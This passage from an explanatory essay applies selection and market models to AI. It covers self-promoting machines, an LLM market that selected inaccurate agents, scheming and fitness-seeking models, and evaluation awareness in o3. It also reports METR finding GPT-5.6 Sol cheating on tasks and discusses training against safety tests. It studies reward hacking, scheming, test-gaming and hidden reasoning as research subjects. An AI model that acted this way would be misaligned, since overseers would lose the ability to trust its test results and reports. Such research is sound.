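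Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient equilibrium is unstable here, and that in the only stable one, machines make nothing but machines and human consumption is zero. In the numerical example, this equilibrium has 300 machines, each with a third of a unit of electricity, which is just enough to make one copy. No other type can make more than one copy with so little power, so none can spread. Bringing back the well-behaved type wouldn't help, because it would make its one copy and have no capacity left for goods.

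*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, calls the result a "stark failure" of the first welfare theorem. The failure is stark partly because the buyers know what they want and prices respond to everything they know.

### A cheat too small to see

Ely and Szentes consider a third case the most realistic. After a machine finishes its work, buyers see a reading of how many copies it made before they buy those copies. The reading is the true number plus a random error between −*a* and *a*. Ordinary machines make one copy each, so their readings lie between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*, and a machine with a reading above 1 + *a* must be self-promoting. In equilibrium, all readings inside the range come from ordinary machines, so buyers treat them alike.

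Ely and Szentes prove that unless the readings are perfect, the only stable equilibrium is again the one with zero human consumption, so the outcome does not improve gradually as the readings get better.

To see why, take a mutant that makes slightly more than one copy, and assume that buyers destroy all its copies whenever the reading is out of range. This is the worst that could happen to it. The mutant escapes if the error is no larger than 1 + *a* − *h*. Write *G*(*x*) for the probability that the error is at most *x*. The mutant's fitness, measured in surviving copies, is then

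**fitness ≥ *h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)**

At *h* = 1 the right-hand side is exactly 1, since an error never exceeds *a*. The mutant spreads if raising *h* a little takes the right-hand side above 1. Its slope is

***G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h* × *g*(1 + *a* − *h*)**

where *g* is the density of the errors, that is, how common errors of a given size are. The first term is the benefit of making more copies, and the second is the cost of getting caught more often. At *h* = 1 the first term equals 1 and the second equals *g*(*a*), the density at the very edge of the range. If errors become steadily rarer towards the edge and the density fades to zero there, the second term vanishes and the slope is 1. Some mutant with *h* just above 1 must therefore leave more than one surviving copy.

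A machine that makes 1 percent more copies gets the whole benefit of that 1 percent, but only the rarest errors will expose it. Cheating half as much halves the benefit but cuts the risk by more than half. If the cheat is small enough, the benefit therefore always exceeds the risk, however small *a* is.

### How long an invasion takes

The theorem doesn't cover how fast the mutant spreads, but a calculation added here gives an idea. Suppose *a* is 0.1 and the errors have a triangular distribution, like the total of two dice, with small errors common and extreme ones rare. A mutant with *h* = 1.01 is exposed only when the error exceeds 0.09, which happens 0.5 percent of the time, so its fitness is at least 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005.

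No mutant can do much better than that under this strict treatment, so the fastest one grows by about 0.5 percent per generation. If it kept growing at that rate, it would need roughly 2,800 generations to go from one machine in a million to being as common as the ordinary type.

For small *a*, the best mutant makes about *a*² extra copies per machine and grows at about *a*²/2 per generation. Better monitoring therefore greatly slows the invasion but never stops it. The mutant reaches parity in about 340 generations with errors of up to 0.3, and in about 276,000 with errors of up to 0.01.

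How long 2,800 generations take depends on what is copying itself. Factory robots that last ten years would need about 28,000 years, while software agents that started a new copy every hour would need less than four months. The first invader does little harm while it spreads, because a machine with *h* = 1.01 makes 0.99 units of goods where an ordinary one makes 1. For people to lose everything, machines would have to go on multiplying or more self-promoting types would have to follow. Ely and Szentes prove that the good equilibrium can be invaded and the bad one can't, but they don't trace how an economy would move from one to the other or how long it might spend in between.

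In Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a response to an earlier draft, Tyler Cowen suggested that rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. These costs might well limit the total number of machines. But an invader needs only a slight advantage over other machines, and costs that rise for all types alike would probably leave that advantage in place.

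### Noise with a sharp edge

The proof assumes that the density of errors is continuous, including at the edge of its range. Rounding errors, for example, do not satisfy this, because they are about equally common up to a limit and never exceed it. With such *uniform* noise, *g*(*a*) is 1/(2*a*) instead of zero, and the slope at *h* = 1 becomes 1 − 1/(2*a*), which is negative whenever *a* is below one half.

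This check and the table below are additions to the paper. The table compares the two kinds of noise for *a* = 0.1. The growth rates assume that buyers destroy every copy with an impossible reading.

| Copies per machine | Exposed, triangular noise | Growth per generation | Exposed, uniform noise | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.002 | 0.02% | +0.18% | 1% | −0.8% |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% | 5% | −4% |
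| 1.02 | 2% | −0.04% | 10% | −8% |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8% | 25% | −21% |

With uniform noise, every mutant becomes rarer, because even the smallest cheat pushes a noticeable share of readings past the edge of the noise's range. The efficient equilibrium can then be stable even though nobody sees the machines perfectly. So "however precise the signal" is true only for signals whose errors tail off. Most measurement errors probably do, so the assumption is reasonable, but the argument depends on it more than the phrase "continuous density" suggests.

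The result also depends on how buyers treat readings that are suspicious but that an ordinary machine could produce. Under triangular noise, an ordinary machine rarely produces a reading of 1.099, and the mutant with *h* = 1.01 produces one about eleven times as often. But if mutants are one in a million, a machine with that reading is still almost certainly ordinary, so buyers have no reason to refuse it.

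A common rule could do better than individual buyers. Suppose that, with *a* = 0.1, everybody destroyed all copies with readings above 1.095, including those from well-behaved machines. By the same arithmetic, selection would then favour machines that make about 1.005 copies. The rule would destroy about one in 200 of their copies, just enough to keep their number steady. A machine that made 1.02 copies would lose about 3 percent of them and slowly die out. People would give up roughly half a percent of their consumption.

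If this calculation is right, the readings in the model already contain enough information to prevent the catastrophe. Owners don't act on it because everyone benefits when a doubtful machine is destroyed, but only its owner bears the loss. This is an ordinary externality, a less mysterious problem than machines that no amount of monitoring can control.

### Exact copies and missing records

A self-promoting machine spreads in the model only because its copies inherit its *h* exactly. Ely and Szentes give robots that build robots as a literal example, and the use of AI in training AI as a looser one. In the looser case, people still decide most of what the next AI is like. If a factory run by AI made too many computers, buyers could install whatever software they liked, so the next AI would not inherit the tendency to overproduce.

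Imperfect inheritance matters a good deal when a mutant's advantage is this small. In the example with *a* = 0.1, the best mutant gains about 0.5 percent per generation against strict buyers. If more than about one copy in 200 reverted to ordinary behaviour, the mutant's share would shrink. A company that occasionally retrained its models for reasons unrelated to self-promotion might accidentally remove the trait or introduce a new one.

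Exact copying also has an advantage, because a whole family of machines shares one *h*. Buyers in the model see one reading per machine and judge its copies by that alone. Nobody inspects the software, combines readings from related machines or looks at what a machine's grandparents did. A single reading with errors of up to 0.1 is almost no evidence of a difference of 0.01. But if buyers averaged about 150 readings from the same family, the difference would be three times the average's typical error, which is fairly strong evidence.

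Pooling readings requires records of which machine descends from which. Laufer and colleagues could reconstruct many family trees on Hugging Face, but such records hardly exist for AI agents that act in markets. In a later version of their survey, Hadfield and Koh point out that courts and credit agencies couldn't work without the registered identities of people and companies, and that AI agents have no such identities. They add that without a reliable record-keeping system, agents might be able to erase or falsify their records.

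Regulators can learn what they need about a car or a drug by testing the finished product, whereas Hadfield and Koh argue that evaluating the largest AI models also requires access to their data and training procedures, which the developers keep secret. Developers do test their own models before release, and a law could require outside audits, but Ely and Szentes's model includes nothing like either.

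Buyers may also decide that checking isn't worth the money. In the numerical example, if machines and goods both sell for 1, the owner of a mutant with *h* = 1.01 loses 0.01 units of goods and gains 0.01 machines to sell. She is no worse off, so she wouldn't pay to check whether her machine is a mutant.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the same problem across the economy. In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of having AI do a task, but the cost of checking the result can't fall as fast because checking takes human time and experience. They observe that the first popular AI products did things people could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. They argue that as agents take on longer jobs, companies will find it profitable to use them unchecked, since each company keeps the gains but shares the risks with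 everybody else. Some agents will then use real resources to produce output that scores well but that nobody wanted.

The obvious remedy is to have AI check AI, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this could produce false confidence if the checker has the same blind spots as the system it checks. Kim and colleagues found shared errors among rival language models, so this is a real worry. Even so, an imperfect checker could help. In the machine economy, catching an extra 1 percent of mutants with *h* = 1.01 each generation would be enough to turn their growth negative, as long as the checker didn't miss the same family every time.

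### Guarantees, brands and contracts

People still buy used cars even though they can't fully judge the quality, and Akerlof lists the institutions that make such trade possible. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. A brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by refusing to buy anything else that carries it. Restaurant chains do well along highways, where few customers know the local alternatives. Patients can tell from a licence that a doctor has reached some minimum standard.

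Warranties and reputation carry over to AI fairly well. A company that promises to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to find out how many it makes, and a well-known developer has more to lose from a scandal than an unknown one. But buyers might never complain about a machine that delivers 99 units of goods instead of 100, and in the model the seller knows no more about the machine's type than the buyer does.

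In his response, Cowen says that, as he reads the draft, people can only deal with a mutant by destroying it if they detect it. He suggests a wider choice of contracts between people and machines. An economist would normally deal with an unreliable agent by paying it in a way that rewards good work, and that could matter for AI systems that respond to rewards. But each machine in this model has a fixed *h* that no payment would change, so a contract would have to influence the firms that build and run the machines.

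Cowen also suggests letting mutants reproduce at the expense of other machines rather than people. Firms that use the displaced machines would then have a direct interest in finding the mutants. In the original model, the losses fall on consumers, who see fewer goods in the shops and cannot trace the shortage to any particular machine.

### Who holds the plug

People in this economy always control the electricity, so they can unplug any machine they like, which Ely and Szentes describe as a best-case assumption. This control protects people when they can recognise which machines to unplug. In the other two cases, they can either switch off machines at random, which leaves the self-promoting share unchanged, or switch off all of them, which also stops the production of goods.

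Control of the electricity may still matter more than the theorem suggests. In the equilibrium where machines make only machines, the prices of machines and electricity are both zero, so firms keep running the machines only because they are indifferent and would lose nothing by stopping.

A small change would stop the machines-only state from being an equilibrium. If people also wanted electricity to heat their homes, electricity would have a positive price, and a firm whose machine makes one replacement and nothing else couldn't pay it. Firms would then switch their machines off. Mutants could still invade the efficient state, however.

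It isn't clear what would happen next, and Ely and Szentes don't cover the case. The economy might end up like Akerlof's used-car market, with firms refusing to run machines they can't trust and people going without the goods that honest machines could have made. That would be a large loss, but people would keep their electricity, and they could start again if they had kept some software they were sure of. There is therefore stronger reason to think the good outcome is unstable than to think it would give way to a particular catastrophe.

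### Accuracy that nobody paid for

Nobody has run the machine economy with real machines. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment, a market of language models in which buyers fail to reward correct answers.

Each simulated market had 20 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before it sees a question. In each of 25 rounds, the agents had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer. If an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers replaced it with a new one. Another copy of the model wrote the new agent's prompt by rewording the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors,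 without any information about what the market rewarded.

In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In a second, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for each *token* (a short piece of text) it wrote. A third version had no payments, and the researchers removed two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

| Market | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
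|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

When only tokens had a price, accuracy collapsed. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth, while one that wrote 160 could last for 17 rounds. The cheaper agents skipped the working, and without it a model gets this kind of sum wrong. By the end, prompts in this market contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder.

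The agents did not plan this. They had no memory, got no feedback and never learned the payment rule. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the outcome to the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks describes, except that no agent was pursuing its own interests.

In the version without selection, rewording the prompts at random seems to have made agents more accurate, perhaps because the model tends to add advice about working carefully. The rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, so it could be chance. If it was real, selection by cost lowered accuracy enough to outweigh the effect of rewording within 25 rounds.

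This is much faster than the 2,800 generations of the earlier example, because the two kinds of hidden fault spread for different reasons. A self-promoting machine gains only a tiny edge from the fault itself, because a larger one would be noticed. The careless calculators gained a large edge from being cheap, which buyers could see, and their inaccuracy spread along with their low price. Across all the agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The same could happen wherever buyers compare prices more carefully than quality, even if machines don't build other machines.

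The experiment used one model and one kind of task, which the researchers chose partly because accuracy on it depends on writing out the steps. They also turned off the model's extended thinking, and the agents could not use a calculator. The payment rule was extreme, since few real customers would keep paying for answers that are wrong nine times in ten. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that careless agents are less likely to succeed where somebody verifies the work, but add that in some fields people can't verify it or don't bother. In their other market, which used the same model and starting prompts, a fine for wrong answers raised accuracy to 94 percent, even though the agents never learned that the fine existed.

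## Selection by training and safety testing

In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, accuracy collapsed because wrong answers carried no penalty. Developers of commercial AI, by contrast, check answers in training and in tests before release. They can also see things that buyers usually can't, including the full *chain of thought*, the working that many models write out before they answer. Developers are therefore better placed than any buyer to keep the models that are good for people and discard the rest.

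Training scores and safety tests mostly measure behaviour. A model can behave well for many reasons, and some of them lead to good behaviour only during testing.

### One behaviour, several motives

Suppose a model learns to write software in training that rewards any program that passes a set of automatic checks. It might do well because it wants high scores. It might want power in the long run, and aim for high scores because only high-scoring models get released. Or it might have no general aim, only habits that scored well on this kind of task. If all three kinds of model write the same programs, they get the same scores, so selecting by score can't favour one kind over another.

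Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to reason about this in December 2025, which they call the *behavioral selection model*. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains the machinery. It starts from a *cognitive pattern*, which is whatever part of a model's thinking drives its actions. A causal diagram then traces what those actions bring about. They affect the model's score, the score affects how training changes the model, and those changes determine whether the pattern still has influence in *deployment*, when people are using the model. The patterns most likely to last are the ones whose actions in training do most to cause their own survival. The post describes three kinds:

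| Pattern | Why it scores well in training | What to expect in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | It wants a high score, or to be selected, for its own sake | It keeps pursuing scores or selection, perhaps in new ways |
| Schemer | It wants power for some long-term goal, and has to be selected first | It tries to take power from people when it can |
| Kludge | It wants a patchwork of things that went with high scores in training | Its habits carry over, but it is unlikely to pursue a new strategy skilfully |

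The table leaves out a model whose goal is to do what its developers intended. With perfect scoring, it would do as well as the three models in the table. But whenever a flaw in the scoring rewards cheating, those three cheat and score higher than this model, which does not cheat.

Developers often see *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to the post, people tend to treat this as one problem, though the motives behind it could differ a lot. It is a bad habit in a kludge, but in a capable model that wants reward for its own sake, it is a warning that the model will look for other ways to get reward as its options grow. *Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs* (Mallen, Deeb and Greenblatt, 2026) provides some evidence for the second reading, reporting that some recent models appear to reward-hack because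 it raises their score.

The causal picture doesn't show which of the three patterns training will produce, since all of them score equally well. It also leaves out a lot, according to the post. A model might reflect on its aims and change them, which the post says could turn out to be the main source of AI motives. AI systems that remember more and communicate more with one another could also pick up motives after training, much as people get many of theirs from culture.

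### Christiano's influence-seekers

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes training as a search through a huge number of *policies*, or ways of behaving, that keeps the ones that score well. Some policies might seek influence for themselves. Once such a policy understands its situation well enough, it will also score well, because a high score is a good way to get influence, so the search has no basis for rejecting it.

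Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. Many different goals would make influence useful, whereas the developers' intended goal is a narrow target, which suggests there are more influence-seeking policies to find. On the other hand, training gradually changes policies that already work, rather than drawing policies at random, so a model might learn to do roughly the right thing while it is still too simple to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano answers that such a model would still have an imperfect idea of its goal. Later on, a slight increase in influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a slightly better idea of the goal would.

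He thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it. The first estimate relies heavily on counting possible goals, which is a poor guide to where a gradual search will end up. The starting point of the search probably matters more, and language models start from human writing.

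His point about what happens next doesn't depend on the count. If people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for any system that wants influence. People can screen out such systems only while they understand the systems better than the systems understand the test. Rice farmers failed at a much easier version of this task when they tried to weed out a grass that resembled rice but had no strategy.

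### Filtering a hundred models

How much a safety test helps depends partly on its error rates. In a hypothetical group of 100 candidate models, 10 have a hidden fault. A test rejects 80 percent of the faulty models and mistakenly rejects 5 percent of the sound ones. On average, 2 faulty models and 85.5 sound ones pass, so 2.3 percent of the models that pass are faulty. The table shows the effect of adding a second test with the same error rates.

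| Tests | Faulty models left | Sound models left | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| One test | 2 | 85.5 | 2.3% |
| A second test that errs independently | 0.4 | 81.2 | 0.5% |
| A second test that catches only a tenth of what the first missed | 1.8 | 81.2 | 2.2% |

The last row describes a second test that misses nearly the same problems as the first. It costs as much to run and rejects as many sound models, but it barely lowers the risk. The benefit of a second test depends on how much its failures differ from those of the first, which a company can't learn by counting its tests.

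The developer also can't easily learn how good a single test is. *Calibrating alignment evals* notes that a 97 percent pass rate means something different if the test catches 60 percent of faults than if it catches 99 percent. In the example, a test that caught only 60 percent of the faulty models would leave 4.5 percent of the survivors faulty, about twice the earlier share. Yet the developer would see 89 or 90 models pass instead of 87 or 88, a difference too small to notice. To measure the catch rate, someone has to plant known faults and count how many the test finds, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

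The calculation also assumes that the developer picks a survivor at random, but in practice it will want the best performer. If the fault is a tendency to cheat, it may also raise performance scores. If each faulty survivor is five times as likely as a sound one to score highest, the chance that the released model is faulty rises to 2 × 5 ÷ (2 × 5 + 85.5), or about 10.5 percent, which cancels the entire reduction in risk from the safety test.

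### Training against a test

A developer with a good test for faults could run it once, after training, and discard any model that fails. Or the developer could make the test part of training, lowering the model's score whenever it fails and adjusting the model until it passes.

In the example above, the second method would start with 10 faulty models, eight of which the test can catch, and train those eight until they pass. If the smallest change that gets a model through the test leaves the fault in place, all 10 will still be faulty, but the test will no longer catch any of them.

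*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), a post by Matt MacDermott, describes a developer with a list of training ideas, only one in ten of which produces an aligned model. The developer's test passes 90 percent of aligned models and fails 90 percent of misaligned ones, but a tiny change to a failing model would make it pass. If the developer tries ideas at random and keeps the first model that passes, that model has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains models to pass the test, the chance probably stays at about 10 percent.

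MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first to manage it does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first person to see it looks up the translation. Both use the same test, but Bob's candidates can adapt to it.

The advantage of testing at the end follows from Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

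**odds that a passing model is sound = (chance that a sound model passes ÷ chance that a faulty one passes) × odds that training produces a sound model**

In MacDermott's case, aligned models are nine times as likely to pass the test as misaligned ones (0.9 ÷ 0.1), so a pass raises the odds that a model is aligned from one to nine to even. If only 1 percent of models were aligned, and aligned models were twice as likely to pass, a pass would raise the chance that a model is aligned to just 2 percent. A model would have to pass seven independent tests of that quality for the chance to exceed one half.

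Training models until one passes is also expensive. With MacDermott's numbers, only 18 percent of models pass, so a developer would train between five and six on average, which may be too many if each costs billions of dollars. The ideas on its list will probably also succeed or fail together, because the same few people thought of them. If so, each failure is a reason to expect the next attempt to fail.

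*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that training on a test affects both terms of the formula. It may well ruin the test, so that the ratio falls to one, but it could also make training more likely to produce a sound model. If that chance rose from 10 to 60 percent, the developer would do better than with MacDermott's 50 percent, even if the test were ruined. According to the reply, this is most plausible early in training, when a model is too simple to fake the right answer and its values are still forming.

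Both are right about the cases they describe, and which case applies has to be checked for each fault. The two methods also overlap in practice, because a company that runs its safety tests only at the end still looks at the results, changes its methods and tries again. MacDermott accepts that this can gradually make a test less reliable, although in ordinary machine learning it does so far less than training directly on the test.

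### Models that recognise a test

A test is less useful if models behave differently when they are being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied it with OpenAI in September 2025. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), of Apollo and OpenAI, discuss it further in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*.

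Researchers studied a part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model that came before any safety training and was meant only to improve the model's abilities. In alignment tests given at the start of this part, the model's chain of thought mentioned being in an alignment test in 2 percent of samples. By the end, it did so in 20.6 percent, although the training itself included no alignment tests. Later training runs showed a similar rise in reasoning about grading and oversight. Longer chains of thought don't explain the increase, because in some tests the reasoning became more common while the length stayed about the same.

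Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that working out how a result will be graded helps in many kinds of task. If so, training for ability unintentionally selects for this habit. Later selection could reinforce it, since companies turn the misbehaviour they catch in use into new tests and then improve their models' scores on them. Filtering the training data may not prevent this. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a short training run in which evaluation awareness rose even though the researchers had first removed every example that showed it.

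It is less clear how much this changes what models do. In one of the o3 tests, thinking about oversight became more common, but the rate of bad behaviour ended about where it began. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the research and finds mixed evidence, though it cites experiments in which thinking about being tested made a model less likely to act covertly. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 37 models with public weights. Twenty-four could tell tests from ordinary use better than chance, but even the best was only moderately good at it. Changing a request's framing significantly affected compliance in 21 of 140 comparisons. Nayan and colleagues conclude that test results give an optimistic upper bound on how safely a model behaves in use.

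In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, safety training cut misbehaviour from 95.2 percent of samples at the end of ability training to 0.7 percent at release. Reasoning about grading and oversight also fell, from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have learned to leave reasoning about the grader out of its chain of thought. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which.

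Evaluation awareness could also undermine the best row of the filtering table. Two tests can miss the same model even if they check for quite different faults, because a model that recognises both as tests, and behaves well for that reason, will pass both.

### When cheating counts as success

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had a related problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) found that the model cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

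| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The first and last differ by a factor of at least 24 solely because they treat the same attempts differently. METR used both people and software to look for cheating. Automatic scoring in training may have neither, and any cheating it misses counts as success, so training reinforces the cheating. METR also thinks the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

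METR nevertheless found the cheating somewhat reassuring because the model's faults were fairly blatant, and OpenAI had caught many of them itself and reported them to METR. This suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. OpenAI also avoids training against the chain of thought, a practice that would reward a model for hiding its intentions. METR adds that it might become *more* worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

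This is sensible, but if bad results show that oversight works and good results may show that it has failed, developers can't reassure anyone with test results alone. METR says that telling the two apart takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which testing before a release doesn't provide. Its own access came under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the report. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

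### Faults that testing removes

Tests still catch many faults, and they sometimes stop a release, as when OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Training against tests can also work better than MacDermott's example suggests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train small language models out of ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, saw the score and tried again.

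For each fault, the score combined three to five tests. It was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed on each test, so a method that closed 80 percent on one test and nothing on another scored zero. Chen and colleagues also withheld a test from the agents, and for all ten faults the top-scoring method improved on the untrained model on that test. The methods they chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of the work, reports that between 26 and 96 percent of the gap was closed, depending on the fault.

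The combination of tests was essential. When the agents worked against a single test for *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that test. It closed only 2.0 percent on a second test for the same fault, and on a third the model got worse (−11.9 percent). Three more teams each worked against a single test of whether models refuse harmful requests. All improved on their own test but, on average, barely improved on the others. Some rejected methods had scored well by making the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests.

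More selection didn't always help. Chen and colleagues took four deception methods from different points in the ranking and put them through an open-ended audit, in which lower scores are safer. A method near the bottom scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. Most of the benefit came from getting halfway up the ranking. Four methods are too few to be sure, but one would expect this pattern if the tests predicted safety well lower in the ranking and poorly near the top.

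These results are good evidence that developers can select against a fault they can describe and measure in several ways. They are much weaker evidence about hidden motives. The target models in the main experiments had at most seven billion parameters, so they were small by current standards and unlikely to scheme, and the hidden test and the audit both measured behaviour. In a further experiment, a weaker Claude model brought an early version of Opus 4.8 to 65 percent on an alignment audit, close to the released model's 72 percent. The agents in that experiment were improving their score on the same kind of audit used to judge the result. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether any of the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

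Anthropic's blog gives the study a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but "well-characterized" describes the findings better. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much of alignment research consists of vaguer tasks whose results are hard to check. Even without sabotage, AI researchers could make systematic errors in such work that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and a developer might then release an unsafe model believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their method cannot be used on a fault that is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it. Other faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and each attempt to fix one would take far longer than half an hour.

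## Whether competition between developers rewards safety

Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that developers can train many faults out of a model if they can describe the faults and measure them in several ways. But this work takes time, money and researchers that could go into making a more capable model, and a rival may skip it. How much care developers take therefore depends partly on whether the market rewards it.

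### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic has bet that competition between developers rewards safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company set out to show that it could build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety. He calls this a *race to the top*. A bank, for example, will pay extra for an agent that doesn't send money to the wrong account. If a careless developer's agent makes that mistake, other banks hear about it and go elsewhere. To win them back, the developer has to become as careful as its rival.

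David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, says the market already punishes models for unpredictable or unauthorised behaviour, in posts quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He argues that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had good business reasons to give up some power for reliability. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, likewise says that people need agents they can trust to do what they ask.

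In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same that day, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the idea a day later. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) calls Anthropic's promise credible because keeping it costs money, gives up confidentiality and lets outsiders publish bad news. The rivals' responses are some evidence for a race to the top, though Altman had a recent scandal of his own to answer for, and companies can copy the promise more easily than they can keep it.

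### Cutting corners to finish first

Amodei also warns of a race to the bottom. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had modelled one more than a decade earlier. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
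2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins the race.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's causes a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, while at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

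Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, since the rival's AI would have been equally likely to work. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added δ to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

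***s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*)**

If this is more than 1, every team chooses total safety. Teams choose less safety when there are more of them or more enmity between them, and more safety when skill matters more. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated with the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
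|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks with safety because they have little chance of winning otherwise. When every team's capability is known to all, the strongest team always wins, but it sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. If it were any more cautious, the second team would be tempted to overtake it by being less careful. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.5, the winner runs a 50 percent risk of disaster, however capable it is.

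Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

Real AI developers are probably closest to the last column of the table, since they can try one another's products and read the same test results. But the model assumes a single race in which a disaster harms every team equally, whereas companies sell many products over many years and can learn from small accidents before a large one.

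The model also has no customers, so safety can only slow a team down. Customers are easy to add. Suppose that their preference for safe models wins back a share *v* of the ground that safety loses. In the case where nobody knows any team's capability, the equilibrium then becomes

***s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n* × (1 − *v*))**

With five teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 60 percent to 20 percent if customers make up half of the lost ground, and to zero if they make up three fifths. The same competition can therefore be a race to the top or a race to the bottom, depending on the value of *v*.

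*v* probably varies a lot between kinds of safety. Customers benefit directly when an agent stays within its instructions. They benefit much less from safeguards against misuse, which are meant to stop some customers from doing what they want and sometimes hinder others. *v* could be negative for those safeguards.

### Profit, whatever the motive

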